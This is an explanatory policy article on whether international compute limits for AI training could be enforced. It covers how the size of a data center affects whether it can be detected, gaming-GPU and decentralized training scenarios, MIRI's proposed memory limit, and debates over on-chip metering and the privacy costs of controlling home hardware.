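Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two tasks to stay manageable even as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Inspectors check each known chip individually, so it matters little whether a violation takes 100,000 chips or 100. Enforcement does cost more as more people become able to cheat. Secret chip factories would be easier to build if cruder chips were good enough, but they would still be larger and easier to spot than the sites using their chips.

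The third task fails first. A smaller site looks more like an ordinary building, and there are more ordinary buildings to rule out.

### How visibility falls with size

Large data centers are detectable mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and removes the heat through rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, yet it fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a building that small with so much cooling equipment looks unusual from above.

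| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible from outside | What it could be confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers on a small building | 335 to 1,325 known data centers of this size or larger, cryptocurrency mines, heavy industry |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | Millions of mid-sized businesses |

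Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, without deliberate concealment, sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable and the chances of detection drop sharply below that. This threshold comes from a single analysis, in which a satellite image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The result shows that detection works at 10 megawatts, but it doesn't rule out detection at 5, and intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

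Sales records and company documents also help identify who owns AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for the largest sites and located 15 percent of the world's AI chips, but it traced more than three-quarters to their owners. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. They say nobody could rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner were actively concealing it.

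### Why gaming cards are different

Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs and leave to later research whether the cards could be used to break an agreement. Most of the methods they describe would fail in homes. The middle case's network of 100,000 cards is about as fast as 10,000 H100s, the number in the smallest data center that satellites reliably find. While running, the cards would draw 32 megawatts, about three times as much as that data center, but only 320 watts in each home. Running a card for eight hours a night would add roughly 2.6 kilowatt-hours, less than a tenth of what an average American household uses in a day.

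There is also no registry of who owns gaming cards, which shops sell to anyone and owners resell. Even if inspectors found a card, they would have trouble supervising it. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident about the first task partly because they leave out general-purpose chips, which lack built-in security features.

Network traffic would be easier to see than in a data center, where computers exchange updates over internal cables that outsiders can't observe. Volunteers have to use the public internet, and their internet providers could notice the volume, since a home computer in a project like INTELLECT-2 would download about 700 GB a night. But volume alone wouldn't prove what the files were, and a law requiring providers to report heavy users would also flag many people who had done nothing wrong.

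Recruitment is a much better clue. If each of the 17,000 owners needed to reach the treaty draft's 10^24 limit had a one-in-1,000 chance of telling the authorities, about 17 would do so, and the chance that nobody did would be about one in 24 million. Even if each owner's chance of talking were only one in 10,000, the project would have just an 18 percent chance of staying secret. Investigators wouldn't need informants to find an open project, because it must publish its software and instructions for joining, which police could follow too.

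Koopmanschap and Barten discuss detection but don't say what should happen after a training run is detected. Detection might not be enough to stop it. Record companies sued thousands of people for sharing music in the 2000s, and file-sharing continued. A training run is easier to disrupt than file-sharing because thousands of people have to keep cooperating for months under organizers they trust. Prosecuting a few organizers, or taking down the servers they rely on, could scare away enough volunteers to stall it.

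Stopping a training run would be harder without central servers. Kryś and colleagues warn that decentralized training could undermine what they call shutdownability, the option of stopping the training or use of a dangerous model. A fully peer-to-peer network would have no obvious person to hold responsible or machine to switch off. The authorities would also have to act during the run, because arresting participants after they have published the finished model would not undo its release.

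### An open project, a state program and one person

| | Open volunteer project | State program | One person at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 100,000 RTX 4080-class cards | 300,000 RTX 4090s | One RTX 5090 |
| Compute before losses from decentralization | 6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 nights | 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days | 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year |
| Likeliest giveaway | Recruitment and informants | Bulk purchases, satellite images, power use, defectors | Something the person says or publishes |
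| Who could respond | Police and courts where the organizers live | Other governments, through inspections or sanctions | Local police, with little to go on |

The state's stock of 300,000 cards is illustrative but plausible. In *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, simulated how many gaming cards Chinese buyers could accumulate over ten years despite American export controls, and estimated hundreds of thousands or even millions. Better enforcement could cut the total to about a third. IAPS also cites news reports that Chinese workshops were already refitting gaming cards with better memory for AI work.

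A government might stockpile gaming cards to save money. High-end cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center chips and offer three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar. IAPS concluded that a government could use such a stockpile to reproduce GPT-4 quickly but not to keep up with the frontier. The stockpile would also probably provide a fifth or less of the computing power China was expected to get from its own AI chips, so a government that can make enough AI chips has little reason to stockpile gaming cards.

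A state that hoarded the cards would face the problems of any secret data center. The 300,000 RTX 4090s would match about 50,000 H100s and use at least 135 megawatts, well above the level that satellites reliably detect when nobody is hiding anything. But Koopmanschap and Barten say they can't rule out a data center of that size escaping detection if it is actively concealed. A state can also intimidate informants in ways a hobby project can't. So of the three cases, the state program is the most powerful and the most likely to stay hidden for a while, although its hardware would be in data halls rather than in people's homes.

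A government could instead try to enlist its citizens' own devices. Scott Alexander considers this in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten), which defends a plan for a US-China agreement. Training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, according to the plan. Alexander can barely imagine the Chinese government enlisting that many, and he thinks it couldn't do so secretly.

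A person training a model at home works alone and leaves no unusual trace. Little of this would be illegal under the treaty draft, since a run of 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP is about an eighth of the size at which training needs approval. Even if a law covered training on a single graphics card, as the Sanders and Casar bill reportedly would for some fine-tuning, the authorities would learn of a violation only if the person told someone or posted the result.

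### How MIRI tried to spare households

The largest set of chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered, 16 H100s, would need two years to reach the ban on new models. That assumes each chip runs at half its 8-bit speed of 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 730 days

Under the same assumptions, one RTX 5090 would take a year and a half to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, so a household with one or two cards would be far from triggering the rules.

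Sites above the limit would need less time. One with 100 H100-equivalents would take about four months, one with 1,000 about 12 days, and one with 10,000 a little over a day. Satellites couldn't reliably pick out the two smaller sites, so the treaty would depend on owners declaring their chips, and on sales records and informants to identify those who didn't.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) also describes a weakness in the original definition of a covered cluster. The draft already prohibited joining small sets of chips into one network, but inspectors who found a single set below the limit would have had trouble proving that it was part of a larger network. In April 2026 MIRI therefore proposed a second limit, on memory. Any set with more than 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s, would have to be registered even if it was slow.

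The memory limit is tighter for gaming cards, which have a lot of memory for their speed:

| Card | Number allowed by the speed limit | Number allowed by the memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | 75 | 40 |
| RTX 4090 (24 GB) | 96 | 53 |
| RTX 4080 (16 GB) | About 158 | 80 |

This assumes that gaming cards count. The revised definition covers "accelerator memory", which would include theirs, but MIRI's explanation of the change mentions high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards don't have. Even if gaming cards do count, an ordinary gamer would stay far below the limit, and exceeding it would take dozens of cards.

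MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and require five times as many separate sites. This estimate is rough because it comes from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to untested scales. A more convincing argument is that someone involved could report the operation. MIRI expects it to need tens of thousands of sites with technicians visiting each one, and the treaty would protect and reward anyone who reported it. The United States and China could also inspect suspicious sites, and evidence from one site might lead inspectors to the rest.

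Better training methods would make the limit of 16 H100-equivalents less effective over time. Scher and colleagues point out that the size of cluster governments have to monitor falls as fast as the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute fell threefold a year, the size would shrink to a single RTX 5090 in about four years, or in less than two if it fell tenfold a year.

### Whether compute limits can last

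In autumn 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball gave reasons to doubt compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He argued that computing keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed limit soon burdens small companies as well as giants. If lawmakers raise the limit, capable small models fall below it, because developers also learn to get more capability from less computing. For example, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months. Ball also thought that o1-preview and o1-mini, two of OpenAI's first reasoning models, would have fallen outside SB 1047, a vetoed California bill meant for the next generation of frontier models.

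Ball thinks decentralized training makes this worse, because enforcing a compute limit depends on somebody seeing the whole run. A cloud company required to identify only its largest customers sees only its own part of the run. He expects the technique to improve because nearly everyone in AI research would benefit from it, including companies short of electricity, universities short of chips and Chinese developers under export controls. He considers a volunteer network like Folding@home unlikely. He worries more that strict control would work like the war on drugs and drive AI development out of the government's sight.

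Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* gives the main reply. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could regulate computing power, say that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers for frontier training, even if they spread a run over many sites. Governments could monitor those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers could share information about large customers. Frontier runs spread over several sites would also need new fiber-optic lines, which are hard to build unnoticed. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, says the internet is too slow and unreliable for training a frontier model on ordinary computers.

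When the article appeared, the largest model it could cite had 10 billion parameters. Covenant-72B is about seven times that size but still far from the frontier, so the reply still holds for frontier-scale training.

Heim and Pilz's count is much less reassuring about a strict chip treaty, because it covers the companies that could train a frontier model. Thousands of companies and universities could reach the treaty draft's much lower limit, and so could a well-organized volunteer project. Ball's objection is therefore strongest against a strict treaty, the one kind of freeze under which gaming cards would matter.

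Some other treaty proposals set looser limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list two that would ban only training runs above 10^27 FLOP, and one of these would require a license for hardware faster than 10^17 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of 480 RTX 5090s. Limits like these are easier to enforce, but they permit training runs larger than any Epoch AI had estimated by late 2025.

Transformer adds the caveat that, whatever the limit, developers need large sites and new cables less as they rely more on reinforcement learning. Erdil cautions that researchers don't yet understand this kind of training well.

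### Controls on future cards

Governments could also try to keep future gaming cards from being used for large AI workloads. The mildest proposals target bulk buyers and would barely affect ordinary gamers. IAPS recommends excluding any future card that is highly suitable for such workloads from the special export permission that gaming cards now have, and requiring exporters to check their customers. Manufacturers could void the warranty and withdraw support for gaming cards used in data centers. Nvidia's driver license already forbids that use, and the company has artificially limited the AI performance of some gaming cards.

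A stronger option is to limit chip production. Alexander defends a plan from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan would leave today's consumer hardware alone. If production seemed on track to reach about twice the current level, governments could introduce cap-and-trade, limiting the total number of ordinary chips and letting manufacturers trade permits to make them. Manufacturers could also redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI, and those would need no permits. Alexander says production would double only in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. He argues that nobody would need a license for a laptop, though buyers might have to pay a tax for a few years.

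The most intrusive option would put a meter in the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 such mechanisms. One design scatters tiny security circuits over a chip. Each circuit reduces an allowance as the chip computes and requires a new license when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1 percent of an H100, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the chips to spread widely. If work had started in late 2026, metered chips would be common between 2032 and 2034. Those estimates are for AI chips, and millions of older gaming cards would still have no meter.

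Software that recognizes training from a computer's behavior is more advanced, but in homes it would produce mostly false alarms. Ansari reports that classifiers have reached 95 percent accuracy in cooperating cloud data centers. Suppose a government could run one on all 150 million desktop cards, 100,000 of which were being used in a banned project, and it misclassified 5 percent of both the participating cards and the rest. It would flag 95,000 participating cards and about 7.5 million others, so only about one in 80 flagged cards would be part of the project.

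### Objections to controlling home hardware

Critics doubt that anyone can separate AI chips from other chips, because graphics and AI both consist largely of multiplying grids of numbers. Readers of Astral Codex Ten who objected to Alexander's article predicted that manufacturers would design chips just below any legal limit, and that regulators would then lower the limit until it covered ordinary computers. IAPS shares part of this concern and knows of no technical definition that chip designers couldn't get around. It would therefore keep the existing distinction, which depends on whether a company designs or markets a chip for data centers.

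Other readers answered that the law often draws arbitrary lines, as in the tests that cars have to pass, and that today's AI chips differ a lot from gaming cards. The chips do differ now, but one of the critics replied that controls on consumer cards would be needed only if those cards had become good enough to train a dangerous model, and that by then the difference might be small.

The second objection concerns ownership and privacy. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, an opinion article, links such controls to the right-to-repair dispute over manufacturers' power to decide what owners may do with devices they have bought. Some of Alexander's readers said they would accept rules only for machines too powerful to run from a normal household socket. An American socket can power two or three RTX 5090s, so this threshold would exempt nearly every home. Even Scher and colleagues call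 the monitoring of consumer computers "certainly not morally desirable".

The third objection is that these measures would raise prices and interfere with other uses. Cap-and-trade would raise prices for everyone who buys a graphics card, including video editors and scientists who simulate proteins. Slowing the arithmetic that AI needs would also slow games that use AI to generate images. Banning decentralized training would mean losing its benefits. Kryś and colleagues point out that decentralized training could let people train models on private data without handing the data to a company, and that collectively owned models could counterbalance the largest AI companies.

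Alexander answers that most of this is ordinary regulation. He compares the plan to American rules on addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and submit to inspections. He says those rules annoy doctors and patients but haven't created a police state. Some of his readers added that hobbyists' preferences should count for little if superintelligence threatens everyone. That argument is persuasive only to people who already accept the threat, and it fails if the controls don't reduce that threat.

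Controls on new cards would work slowly, because they leave about 20 million capable cards in people's homes. Checks on bulk buyers could begin much sooner and would cost households almost nothing. These checks would also address a state program, which would have far more computing power than a volunteer network or one person at home.
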